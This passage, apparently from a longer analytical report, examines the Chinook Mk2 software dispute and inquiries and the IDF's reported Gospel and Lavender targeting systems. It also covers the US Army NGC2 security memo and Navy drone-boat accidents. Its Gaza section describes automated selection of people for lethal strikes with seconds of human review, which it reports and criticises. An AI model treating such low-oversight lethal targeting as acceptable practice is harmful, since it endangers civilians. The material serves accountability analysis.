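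The squadrons kept flying their Mk2s. ZD576 had reached its base at Aldergrove in Northern Ireland on 31 May, with only 57 flying hours since its upgrade. It took off with its passengers while the test pilots' Mk2s were still grounded.

Philip and colleagues saw nothing unusual in this. Test pilots push an aircraft towards its limits, and a pause in their work does not cancel the limits they have already cleared for everyone else. Boscombe Down accepted the manufacturers' answers, resumed flying in October 1994 and asked for no new restrictions. Their defence is good when the doubt concerns a condition squadrons can avoid, such as ice, but weaker for a software fault that might appear at any weight or speed. Elsewhere in their review, in a passage that the Chinook Justice Campaign quotes on its website, Philip and colleagues attribute the decision to stop flying to "a lack of understanding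 of the cause of these malfunctions", and the squadrons understood the cause no better than the testers did.

In 2000 the ministry told the Public Accounts Committee that Boscombe Down's software experts had been there only to give advice. One defence minister described the FADEC problems before the crash as "relatively trivial", according to TechTarget's *RAF JUSTICE*, a dossier on the case. The suppliers nevertheless made nine changes to the software later in 1994. The minister John Spellar told Parliament that, of the two potentially most significant changes, one guarded against an engine shutting down and the other against an engine running up out of control (Hansard for 19 March 2001). The testers' concerns were evidently worth addressing. The Mk2 received its full release in September 1998, almost five years after the interim one.

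### The board of inquiry and the dead pilots

An RAF board of three officers, all with recent Chinook experience, began work at the crash site the next day. The helicopter carried no cockpit voice recorder or flight data recorder, and fire had damaged most of the fuselage. A. N. Cable, the civilian inspector who examined the wreckage, called the evidence "remarkably thin". He found signs that both engines had been running normally and no sign of a malfunction that could have contributed to the crash, except possibly in the radar altimeter. But he could not confirm that the aircraft had been fully serviceable before it hit the ground.

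Accounts differ on how much the board knew about the software. Philip and colleagues found that it had looked into the FADEC's problems and taken them seriously, but left them largely out of its report because there was no evidence that a malfunction had occurred. *RAF JUSTICE* claims that investigators knew nothing of the EDS findings or of ZD576's full fault history. These accounts could both be true if the board knew the system was troublesome but had not seen the worst evidence.

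The board reported in February 1995 that the crew had most probably chosen a rate of climb too gentle to clear the cloud-covered high ground. It did not find the pilots negligent. Two senior officers then reviewed the report, as RAF procedure required. Air Vice Marshal Sir John Day concluded that the pilots, Flight Lieutenants Jonathan Tapper and Richard Cook, had been "negligent to a gross degree", and his superior, Air Chief Marshal Sir William Wratten, agreed.

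RAF rules allowed such a finding against dead aircrew only if there was "absolutely no doubt whatsoever", because the dead cannot defend themselves. Day started from the premise that the pilots had flown a serviceable aircraft into a cloud-covered hill. Cable had declined to confirm that premise, and Day later indicated to Lord Philip's panel that he had relied on his own judgement instead. When officials first took the matter to the defence secretary, Malcolm Rifkind, they did not tell him that the reviewing officers had gone further than the board, or what standard of proof applied.

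From then on, the ministry could hardly admit serious doubts about the helicopter without also admitting that it had wrongly blamed the two dead pilots.

### Sixteen years of inquiries

At the Scottish fatal accident inquiry in 1996, Sheriff Sir Stephen Young heard 38 witnesses over 18 days and had the power to make them attend. He could not determine the cause of the crash even on the balance of probabilities, a far lower standard than the RAF's. He thought accepting the board's explanation would take a speculative leap. The ministry replied that he had uncovered nothing the RAF did not already know and that it could reopen the case if new evidence emerged, and it gave much the same answer for the next 14 years.

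In 1998 the Commons Defence Committee held a single hearing and took no view on the cause. It thought the Mk2 fleet reasonably safe but was concerned that the software still lacked final approval. In 2000 Britain's national auditor found that the disagreement over the FADEC had not significantly affected the helicopter's entry into service. The Commons Public Accounts Committee considered the auditor's report the same year and was much harsher. It concluded that the ministry had accepted the helicopter through a flawed process, without independent verification of the software, and that the ministry's assurances of safety were unconvincing. It also concluded that the evidence did not justify the finding of gross negligence.

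The committee reached these conclusions without the full record. The ministry refused to give it details of FADEC incidents before the crash and declined to publish the EDS assessment, as Computer Weekly reported at the time. It also refused to give the pilots' families a copy of Boscombe Down's assessment. The ministry's formal reply of March 2001 explained why it had released the aircraft with limits. The reply also pointed out that the Mk2 had arrived on time, below budget and with more capability than the RAF had asked for, although this did not show that the software was safe. The ministry again saw no new evidence. The committee protested that the reply was inadequate and partial.

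In 2001–02, a House of Lords committee of five peers under Lord Jauncey, a Scottish judge, examined only whether the negligence finding was justified. The committee heard from an expert on digital engine controls and from Squadron Leader Robert Burke, the former test pilot at the Chinooks' home base, and unanimously decided that the finding was not justified. The ministry answered that the alternative explanations were implausible. It said that the pilots' selection of a new waypoint on the navigation computer shortly before the crash proved they were in control, and that a catastrophic fault could not have gone unnoticed in flight.

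Jauncey's son now says that the committee did not know of concerns at Boscombe Down that came out later, and that it would have worked quite differently if it had, according to West Coast Today's *Son of Chinook crash inquiry judge calls for fresh review*. But the committee did know about the software dispute, which its report discussed at length. The son may mean the letter of 2 June 1994, which became public two years after his father's death.

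**Lord Philip's review (2010–11).** Liam Fox, then defence secretary, asked three senior politicians and Philip, a retired judge, to examine all the evidence on the board's findings. They could invite witnesses but not compel them. They concluded that the reviewing officers had presumed negligence where evidence was missing, and that the RAF's legal advice had been unclear and wrong. They also found it "extremely regrettable" that the ministry had been so intransigent about rules it did not properly understand. In July 2011, Fox set aside the finding of negligence, 16 years after Day and Wratten made it, and apologised to the pilots' families.

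The pilots were cleared because of the standard of proof, and the review did not decide whether the RAF should have been flying the Mk2. Fox told the Commons that anyone alleging a cover-up of technical shortcomings would "find no support here" (statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament, *Mull of Kintyre Review*, 2011).

### Whether the software played a part

The physical evidence suggests that the engines did not fail. Besides Cable's findings on the engines, two simulations of the last seconds matched a steady climb at about 150 knots, and the crew made no emergency call. The Register's *Please shut up about the Mull of Kintyre Chinook crash* (2010) argues that the helicopter much more probably came out of cloud too close to rising ground to avoid it. To have caused the crash, the software would have had to fail almost exactly as the helicopter was nearing a hill.

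Investigators found an E5 code, the same one as in the 1989 accident, in the memory of ZD576's engine control. Spellar called it a "soft fault" that had no effect on the control of the aircraft and could have occurred at any time since the unit's delivery (Hansard for 30 April 2001). A power interruption could trigger it. On that account, the code is weak evidence about the crash.

The software could also have contributed without any engine failing. Boscombe Down had warned of false "Engine Fail" lights, and the board of inquiry listed distraction as a possible factor. A crew looking at a warning light in poor visibility might turn away from a hill too late. There is no evidence that this happened, and because the helicopter had no recorder, there may never be any. The possibility is far from enough to explain the crash, but it was reason enough to doubt the negligence finding.

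### The families' campaign

Many of the passengers' families, now organised as the Chinook Justice Campaign, want a judge-led inquiry into why the ministry allowed the helicopter to fly. The government refused in 2025, calling the crash a tragic accident that six inquiries had already examined (MyFinanceReporter, *Chinook Justice Campaign Escalates Fight for Public Inquiry After 30 Years*, 2025). Some of the files are to stay closed until 2094.

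Fox has changed his position. According to West Coast Today's *Former Defence Secretary*, he wrote to the prime minister, Keir Starmer, in June 2026 that "vital information may have been withheld from ministers and parliament" and that the ministry had given the 2011 review incorrect information about airworthiness. Two members of Philip's panel, Baroness Liddell and Lord Bruce, also support a new investigation. One document at issue is an internal RAF review of Chinook airworthiness, dated August 1992. *Chinook Airworthiness Review Team (CHART)*, a web page by one of the campaign's experts, claims that none of the earlier inquiries mentioned it and that he, not the ministry, gave Philip the full text.

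The High Court heard *Chinook Justice Campaign -v- Secretary of State for Defence* on 14 July 2026 and refused the families permission to proceed. Mr Justice Butcher held that they could have brought their claim once the 2011 review ended, and had shown no good grounds for waiting more than 14 years, according to Scottish Legal News' *Chinook crash legal challenge against MoD thrown out*. He did not rule on whether the aircraft had been fit to fly. The families plan to go to the European Court of Human Rights, as West Coast Today's *Chinook families vow to fight on* reports.

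The ministry had told the court that a new investigation would serve no practical purpose. Four days before the hearing, it had recalled about 280 files from its archive to answer the families' questions and had requested another 110. Gaynor Tobias, whose husband died in the crash, asked how the ministry could be confident that nobody else needed to investigate when it had not finished reading its own papers.

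The campaign has since sent the ministry more than 300 questions. According to HeadTopics' *MoD Faces Data Privacy Complaint Over Chinook Disaster Disclosure*, a summary of a Daily Mail story, answers to 20 of them were nearly ready at the last report, and Andy Burnham, who succeeded Starmer as prime minister in July, has promised to meet the families before Christmas.

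## Israel's AI targeting systems in Gaza

Israeli intelligence officers say that early in the war in Gaza, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) checked a system that picks out suspected militants, found that it misidentified about one person in ten, and then told officers to rely on it. The IDF denies that any system selects targets and says analysts may not rely on one alone.

Most of the officers' claims first appeared in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and its Hebrew-language sister site, Local Call. The officers spoke anonymously, and describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel. +972 shared its accounts with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024), so the Guardian's coverage is not independent confirmation. The Washington Post's own later interviews support some of the claims and complicate others.

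### Buildings and people

The Gospel system (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes structures to attack. *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation, describes it as software built on hundreds of predictive algorithms. These search intercepted communications, satellite images and social media for signs of tunnels, rockets and other military sites. An analyst vets each recommendation, and if it passes, a senior officer adds it to a "target bank". Gospel also recommends strikes on private homes where suspected members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad live, according to +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023).

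Gospel greatly increased the supply of targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the army had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, while the new system produced 100 a day during the 11-day war of 2021. In the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, the IDF attacked 15,000 targets, or about 430 a day, compared with about 140 a day in the 2021 war. These figures do not show that the targets were wrong, but a source who had worked in the army's targeting division told +972 Magazine that staff had no time to study a target in depth and felt judged by how many they generated.

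Drawing on interviews with six intelligence officers, Abraham (2024) reports in *'Lavender'* that the Lavender system rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Engineers trained the software on data about known members, and it then looked for their typical characteristics among Gaza's 2.3 million residents. A person's score could rise if they were in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changed their phone number or address.

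Someone has to decide how high a score makes a person a target. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that superiors constantly demanded more targets, and that on days when too few people scored above the threshold, the army used a lower threshold for its attacks. At its peak, he said, the system flagged 37,000 people. Other software, including a program called Where's Daddy?, tracked the people on the list and alerted officers when they entered their family homes.

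### One in ten

According to Abraham's sources, officers at first used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people it had selected. They judged that Lavender had correctly identified a person's affiliation with Hamas in 90 per cent of cases, and the army then approved sweeping use of the system. From then on, officers say, they had to treat its selections more or less as orders.

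If a tenth of Lavender's selections are wrong, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people flagged at its peak would not belong to the group. That rate comes from a sample, so the true rate is uncertain. If the staff checked 300 people, for example, it could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 13 per cent, or roughly 2,500 to 5,000 of the 37,000.

The sample is a more doubtful guide to the accuracy of the longest list. When the army lowered the threshold, it added people who resembled known militants less closely, and a larger share of them were probably mistakes. For 90 per cent of 37,000 to be correct, Lavender would have had to find 33,300 genuine members. Israel put Hamas's membership at about 30,000 at the time. Islamic Jihad's fighters could make up the difference, but only if the software had found nearly every militant in Gaza. More likely, the error rate was higher when the list was longest,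 or the army was counting more kinds of people as members.

B. said the army sometimes used a broader definition, and that Lavender then picked out police officers and civil defence workers. A source who worked with the team that trained the software told Abraham that its training data included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. He objected that this made the system more likely to select civilians, because it learned to treat civilian communication patterns as suspicious. If the people who checked the sample used the same broader definition, they would have counted a flagged civil defence worker as a correct identification.

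The error rate also does not measure how many mistakes led to strikes, because after Lavender flagged a man, officers still had to find him, decide that the expected civilian deaths were acceptable, and choose a weapon. They skipped some low-ranking targets in high-rise buildings to save expensive precision bombs.

The officers also disagree about how long these strikes lasted. One officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two. If he is right, much of it happened before the army approved the automatic use of Lavender, and the one-in-ten rate would apply to fewer strikes than the figure of 37,000 suggests. Others describe tens of thousands of people being added to the tracking programs some weeks later, after Israeli ground forces entered Gaza.

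The rate also does not measure the harm from strikes on people Lavender identified correctly. Two sources said that in the early weeks of the war, the army allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. Under those limits, a strike on a Hamas member at home with his family could kill more civilians than a strike on a misidentified man who lived alone.

### Twenty seconds

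B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly checking that the target was a man. The armed groups have no women in their military wings, so the army assumed that a female target was a mistake. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

The check could miss what B. described as the most common error, following a phone to the wrong person. A woman's voice would reveal that a militant had given his phone to his wife, but if he had given it to his son or brother, the voice would still be male. According to B., officers checked more carefully at first and stopped once the system seemed to be right most of the time. This resembles automation bias, the tendency to overlook the occasional mistakes of an aid that is usually right, but the officers say their superiors had approved the short check.

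Two of the officers defended the practice. One argued that nobody has time in wartime to investigate every junior militant, so the army must accept the software's margin of error. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Hamas-led militants had killed around 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023, and B. said everyone in his unit, including him, had lost someone. Grieving soldiers may make poor judges, as he suggests, but that is also a reason to give them clear rules for checking and enough time to follow them.

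The people Dwoskin interviewed describe a less uniform process. Vetting a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender took anywhere from three minutes to five hours. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a prediction by Lavender, but the army reduced this to one when the war began. At times they only had to confirm that the target was male, and some poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division attacked people without corroborating the prediction at all. One person thought it reasonable to halve the work in wartime but objected that soldiers "sometimes cut all the work".

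A soldier also described a method for estimating how many civilians were in about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts divided the number of mobile phones connecting to a nearby tower by the number of people thought to live in the district. If the result was 25 per cent or less, the software showed a green light and the building could go to a commander for a decision. Because the figure covered the whole district, a building full of families would get a green light if the streets around it were empty. The method also missed children and anyone whose phone battery had run out. The soldier was stunned by how crude it was. He said telephoning residents would have been more accurate but much slower.

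### Doubts inside Unit 8200

Many of these tools came from Unit 8200, the army's electronic intelligence unit. Its leaders considered hiring Palantir, the maker of Maven, but decided to build their own software. The unit that built the tools also held most of the evidence about how well they worked, whereas an outside supplier could have either reported faults or hidden them.

Dwoskin reports that officers had worried about the technology for years before the war. Former commanders met to discuss what they saw as a "religious attitude toward AI" under Yossi Sariel, who took command in 2021. Internal auditors found that some Arabic-processing tools failed to recognise important slang, and an audit of one language tool found its predictions less accurate than a human officer's. These audits covered language software, so they do not confirm Lavender's reported error rate, which came from the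 sample check. Errors in the language software could still affect targeting if other systems use its output.

Senior commanders had little chance of noticing such mistakes. An analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, but commanders could not tell from the daily intelligence reports whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person. One former senior official doubted that even the people who wrote the reports always knew.

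Unit 8200 once encouraged junior analysts to go over their bosses' heads and warn top commanders directly. Two former senior military leaders told Dwoskin that the emphasis on technology had weakened this "culture of warning". Before the October attack, an experienced analyst uncovered Hamas's plans to break through the border but could not get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time. This suggests that anyone reporting faulty software would also have found it harder to reach someone who could act, although her warning was about the enemy and does not show how the unit treated software reports.

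### The military's account

The IDF reject the officers' description of both systems. In a statement that the Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024), they call Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and say that they do not use AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024; last updated October 2026), a longer explanation, says that Lavender organises information about members of armed groups and is not a list of people whom the army may attack.

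The longer document sets out the review that the rules require:

1. Gospel may suggest that an analyst look into a building, or Lavender may supply information about a person.
2. The analyst examines the basis for the suggestion independently and decides whether the target meets the legal definition.
3. An authorised intelligence officer approves the identification.
4. An operational commander decides whether to strike, after hearing from other specialists and weighing the military advantage against the expected harm to civilians in that particular strike.

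Under these rules, neither tool can be the sole basis for a target. The IDF also says the tools reduce errors by giving analysts better access to information. This is plausible, because analysts searching through thousands of intercepted calls also miss things, and software may find a contradiction they would overlook.

Some of the military's earlier statements fit poorly with its denials. In November 2023 its spokesperson said that Gospel used automatic tools to "produce targets at a fast pace". Earlier that year, in a lecture, the head of Unit 8200's data science centre had described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants. Footage and slides that Abraham obtained show the system ranking people by similarity before officers set a threshold. The same commander emphasised that people "of flesh and blood" make the decisions. His lecture contradicts the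 claim that the IDF do not try to predict who is a militant, but it does not show that the army let software decide whom to kill.

The two sides may also be describing different things, since the IDF mostly explain what their procedures require, while the officers describe what they say happened in the first weeks of the war. Records of who opened which file, for how long, and what other evidence they looked at could settle much of the dispute, but the military's document contains no such data and gives no error rate for either tool. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, argues that the evidence points to a greater interest in speed than in accuracy, but accepts that nobody can fully verify the reports without access to the systems.

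Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools, including Gospel and Lavender, and concluded that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. It sent the Israeli military detailed questions on 13 May 2024 but, according to its *Gaza*, was still waiting for a reply about ten months into the war. In 2025 The Guardian asked how Unit 8200 prevents its machine-learning models from worsening inaccuracies and biases, and also received no answer.

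The researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak think the argument over accuracy misses the main problem. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview about their analysis of Lavender, they argue that using Lavender breaks international humanitarian law and that the harm comes from its design. If the officers are right about the sample check, Lavender was working about as well as the army expected. An engineer looking for a malfunction might find none, and the people to question would be the commanders who accepted an error rate of one in ten.

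### What the official bodies did

Sources told Abraham that by April 2024 the army had stopped generating large numbers of junior targets to attack in their homes. They attributed the change to American pressure, the destruction of most of Gaza's housing, the displacement of its people, and a wish to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. They did not cite Lavender's mistakes as a reason.

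The IDF say they investigate exceptional incidents. A fact-finding mechanism in the General Staff, which dates from the 2014 Gaza war, collects evidence about strikes that may have broken the law. It passes its findings to the military advocate general, the army's chief lawyer, who decides whether to open a criminal investigation. The advocate general's corps also gives legal advice on targeting, and one of Abraham's sources said its international law department gave "sweeping approval" to the high limits on civilian deaths. If that is true, the office that decides whether to open criminal investigations into these strikes also helped set the rules for them.

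In another +972 investigation, *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) reports that by August 2026 the military had examined only about 150 cases out of tens of thousands of strikes, and that no senior officer had stood trial. Those figures come from a summary in *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu* by TRT Haber, a Turkish state broadcaster openly hostile to Israel.

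Even if all 150 investigations were thorough, they would not show how accurate Lavender is, because investigators choose incidents that look wrong, which are not a fair sample of all strikes. To measure accuracy, they would have to choose flagged people at random, as intelligence staff reportedly did in October 2023, and compare each one with independent evidence. According to Ben Daniel, the army records as a terrorist everyone it kills after an algorithm has flagged them. If so, its figures for militants killed would include anyone Lavender had misidentified, and nobody could use those figures to find the errors.

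Israel also has oversight bodies outside the army. The State Comptroller can audit the military, and the Foreign Affairs and Defence Committee of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, supervises it. One of the committee's subcommittees deals with intelligence in closed session. The Knesset can keep parts of the comptroller's defence reports secret.

Israel's Supreme Court set a standard for such cases in 2006, when it ruled on the army's policy of targeted killings. It required well-founded information about a person before an attack and, afterwards, a thorough and independent investigation of how precisely the army had identified the target. That policy covered selected individuals, and investigating thousands of strikes this way would take far more people and time. Dwoskin notes that South Africa's genocide case against Israel in The Hague raises the question of whether software made crucial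 decisions about what to bomb.

Much of this oversight happens in secret, so a lack of published findings does not mean that nobody has looked. The army, for example, reportedly carried out the sample check in October 2023, and the public learned of it more than five months later, when officers spoke to a journalist. A comptroller or a Knesset subcommittee could also have examined Lavender in secret. Outsiders could not then know whether the reviewers had seen the original data or only the army's description of it.

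### Microsoft's inquiry

In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of vast numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Microsoft hired a law firm to investigate. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reports and had therefore switched off some cloud storage and AI services for a unit in Israel's defence ministry.

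Microsoft investigated whether a customer had broken its terms of service, which forbid mass surveillance of civilians. It relied on its own business records and did not look at the customer's stored data. Intelligence sources had told the reporters that the recordings helped officers prepare air strikes, but Microsoft did not test whether Gospel or Lavender identified targets correctly, and it could not have determined this from records of storage use. In an earlier review, published in May 2025, the company found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers.

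Israel's oversight bodies are far more entitled to see the military's records than Microsoft is, but Microsoft publicly announced and explained its decision. The decision may have had little practical effect, since an Israeli official told Ynetnews that the military was continuing to develop its AI with help from other large international companies.

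## Two leaked US warnings in 2025: an Army command network and Navy drone boats

In 2025, reporters obtained two internal warnings about new American military software. An Army official had rated a prototype command network a "very high risk" to security, and four sailors had written that the software steering a group of drone boats could get someone killed. The armed forces were still testing both products, which is when faults should be found. Both depended on Lattice, a software platform made by the Californian defence technology company Anduril.

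### What the Army's memo found

The U.S. Army wants its Next Generation Command and Control system (NGC2) to replace separate programs for artillery, supply and airspace with one shared pool of data that units can also run AI tools on. It announced the prototype contract, worth about $100 million, on 18 July 2025 in *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (U.S. Army, 2025). Anduril led the team, which included Microsoft and Palantir, the maker of Maven.

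Seven weeks later, on 5 September, Gabriele Chiulli signed a memo on the prototype's security. Chiulli was its authorising official and could keep it off military networks, unlike the Chinook's testers, who could only advise.

"We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," Chiulli wrote, adding that the Army could not verify that the software was secure either. Stone (2025), in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk,' US Army memo*, a Reuters report, lists the faults behind these complaints:

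- Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or job.
- The system kept no log of what users did.
- It hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 high-severity vulnerabilities, and three others had more than 200 each that someone still needed to assess.

These faults make each other worse. If the system limited access by role, a supply clerk could see fuel stocks but not intelligence reports. Without those limits, an enemy who stole the clerk's password could see as much as one who stole a general's. A log might show the clerk's account opening intelligence files at three in the morning, but the prototype had no log. A flaw in an outside application might let an intruder in without any password. Chiulli worried that an adversary could gain "persistent undetectable access", and without a log it would be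 hard to establish afterwards whether one had.

The vulnerability counts are the weakest part of the memo. Code scanners often flag harmless code, and nobody had yet sorted through the 600 or more findings in the three applications. As with the anomalies in the Chinook's engine code, the number mainly shows how much checking remained. The memo also covered only security, not whether the AI tools on the network produced good advice.

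Pomerleau reports in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that Chiulli also suggested a cause, "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight".

### The replies

Pomerleau's outlet, the trade news site Breaking Defense, broke the story on 1 October. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, replied that the Army had quickly identified the vulnerabilities and helped the programme office and the supplier to "put mitigations in place" (Collins, 2025, *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*). Two days later, Garciga told Stone that he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities and that many of the problems had taken days or weeks to fix.

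Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already addressed the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Palantir's shares closed 7.5 per cent lower on the day of the Reuters report.

None of them said that Chiulli had been wrong on 5 September. Palantir's answer is compatible with the memo, since the vulnerabilities Chiulli counted were in other companies' applications, but it does not address access or logging across the combined system. Garciga and Anduril claimed that things had changed since the memo, which is plausible because engineers can sometimes switch on access controls that a product already has. But the Army could also mitigate the risk without repairing the flaw, by removing an application from the tablets or limiting who took part in an exercise. The flaw would still be there when the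 application or the other users came back.

The Army held an exercise called Ivy Sting on 15 September, ten days after the memo. According to dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, officials said their measures had allowed it to go ahead "without delay". Garciga still counted one faulty application on 3 October, so the Army had presumably kept that application out of the exercise or accepted the risk. Chiulli evidently did not block the exercise, but the Army has not said publicly what conditions, if any, Chiulli set.

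### From prototype to "ready to scale"

Further exercises followed at Fort Carson, Colorado, home of the 4th Infantry Division. In the third Ivy Sting exercise, the division met 11 of its 13 critical objectives, and its commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, called the testing "massively successful", according to The Washington Times (2025). Some of the software was not ready, though it was not due until January.

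In March 2026 the Army signed a ten-year contract with Anduril worth up to $20 billion. That figure is a ceiling, not a sum committed to the network. Breaking Defense's *Army picks Anduril to lead Next Gen C2 common data layer baseline* explains that the contract consolidates other agreements and lets the Army choose among Anduril's hardware and software.

The more important decision for NGC2 came on 22 June, when the Army chose Anduril to lead the common data layer, which carries information between the Army's systems and applications. Anduril and Lockheed Martin had spent the previous year testing separate versions with two divisions. Lockheed will keep adapting the network for the 25th Infantry Division but will now help install Anduril's layer there, according to DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline*. In September 2025, poor access control in Anduril's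 version affected one division's prototype, but a similar weakness in a common layer could affect every unit that uses it.

The Army planned to equip all 11 divisions with the network within five years. Dan Driscoll, the Army secretary, told senators in May 2026 that he wanted to do it in two or three, and that the only obstacle was the pace of spending. On 29 July, after a large exercise at Fort Irwin, California, the Army announced that the network was ready to scale, starting with I Corps headquarters later that year. Ellis described the network as "functional but not optimized" in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026).

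In Congress, an amendment by Representative Andrew Garbarino would have withheld half of the network's 2026 funding until the Army secretary submitted a report. The draft, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* (Garbarino, 2025), is dated 27 August 2025, nine days before the memo, so it cannot have been a response to Chiulli's warning. The final version of that year's defence authorization act also withheld half the money until the Army supplied more details, according to Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Seek To Fence Off Half Of NGC2 Funding*. This gave the Army a strong reason to explain its plans, though such an explanation would not be an independent test of the network.

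### Whether anyone checked the repairs

Almost a year after the memo, Joe Welch, the official in charge of modernising the Army's command systems, told reporters at Fort Irwin that every application goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before soldiers use it, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). If so, the Army has dealt with Chiulli's complaint about unassessed applications. Army Cyber Command, which defends the service's networks, had also assessed the system alongside tests over the previous year and passed its findings to the developers.

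The most concrete sign of improvement comes from Lieutenant Colonel Ruben Rangel of the 4th Infantry Division, who told Axios that during recent testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether an intruder had compromised it. Chiulli had complained in September 2025 that the Army lacked this kind of visibility. The incident shows that the Army can monitor applications, but the memo's first two complaints were about users.

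Ellis also told reporters that an earlier version had made soldiers repeatedly enter long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders got the suppliers to replace this with a single login. The change is sensible, since soldiers tend to bypass security that gets in their way. But because one login now opens everything a user is allowed to see, limits on each user's access are more important.

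All of this comes from the Army. Cyber Command is separate from the programme office, so its assessments may well be a serious check, but the results do not appear to be public. There also appears to be no published independent check of whether the Army fixed the faults in the memo. The Pentagon's operational test office would be an obvious body to do one, but the department cut it back in 2025. GAO published a report on the network on 20 August 2026, and MeriTalk's account of it is about money and timing. The Army had requested about $3.3 billion for the 2026 financial year without a full estimate of the network's lifetime cost or a detailed schedule for issuing it to units.

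The exercises are only a partial substitute. At Fort Irwin, some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of the system, and others kept whiteboard maps as a backup because they were still learning to use their tablets. Exercises are a good way to expose such problems because soldiers notice when a screen stops working, but they would probably not notice an intruder reading the data.

### The drone boats that stopped

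The Navy's problems began earlier and were more visible. In May 2025 it tried to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice, but more than a dozen rejected their commands and automatically idled. Stopping may be the safest response for a single boat that cannot process a command, but a group of stationary boats is a hazard to everyone else in an exercise. Personnel towed the boats ashore overnight, finishing at nine the next morning.

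The incident became public in November, in The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025). Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown* reproduces the passage, which describes a routine follow-up report with unusual comments from four sailors. They complained of constant breaches of safety and operational security, and of "contracting performer misguidances", for which they named Anduril. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone immediately corrected and vetted the software's configuration. The Navy told the newspaper that it had handled the exercise safely.

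The sailors' warning was credible because they had been there, named the supplier, and asked for something that others could check. Their term "misguidances" is less clear, and could cover anything from poor advice to false assurances.

### A capsized towboat and a collision

On 23 June, crews at Channel Islands Harbor in California were preparing another test of drone boats for Replicator, a $1 billion Pentagon programme to acquire thousands of aerial and sea drones. The programme's deadline was less than two months away. The boats were Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft, 16-foot vessels made by BlackSea Technologies. Some ran Anduril's software and others ran a rival system from L3Harris, a large defence contractor. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled until the boats were* (2026) reproduces a passage from the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*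 that reconstructs what happened.

Towboats were pulling the drone boats out to sea, with the drones' engines in neutral and their autonomy mode off. Then autonomy mode came on in a drone running the L3Harris software. That mode required the drone to stay 80 metres from every other object, but it was still tied to its towboat. It lurched forward, repeatedly sped up and slowed down, and swung back and forth in front of the towboat until the towboat capsized and threw its captain into the water. The captain had no way to take control of the drone. For reasons that remain unclear, the drone then turned and sped towards the capsized boat. Another captain steered his vessel between them, and a third boat picked up the man in the water, who had no serious injuries. The episode lasted three minutes.

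In its first public explanation, reported in DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, the Navy said the drone had received an "inadvertent command" that turned on its engine. A spokesperson did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical malfunction had sent the command. The Navy had halted the activity for a safety stand-down and was adding safety procedures.

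According to Manson, a safety investigation soon found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that disabled the lock on the autonomy mode. L3Harris said the operator was not one of its employees. The programme then fitted the boats with a physical button to block accidental commands and made them clearly display which mode they were in.

The operator made a mistake, but the design let one stray message release a boat tied to a crewed vessel. Similarly, the order to ready the Patriot launchers in 2003 was a routine action that had a much larger effect than the person who gave it expected.

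Another accident followed within weeks, during a July test meant to show off the Pentagon's best drone boats. One vessel stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software glitch, a second drone boat hit its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and crashed back into the water. BlackSea had built one of the boats and its competitor Saronic the other. Reuters obtained videos and published the story on 20 August. An anonymous source with direct knowledge blamed both the June capsizing and the July collision on a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the separate autonomy software. This account adds a software problem to the operator's mistake as a cause of the June accident. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment.

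### Contracts and an admiral

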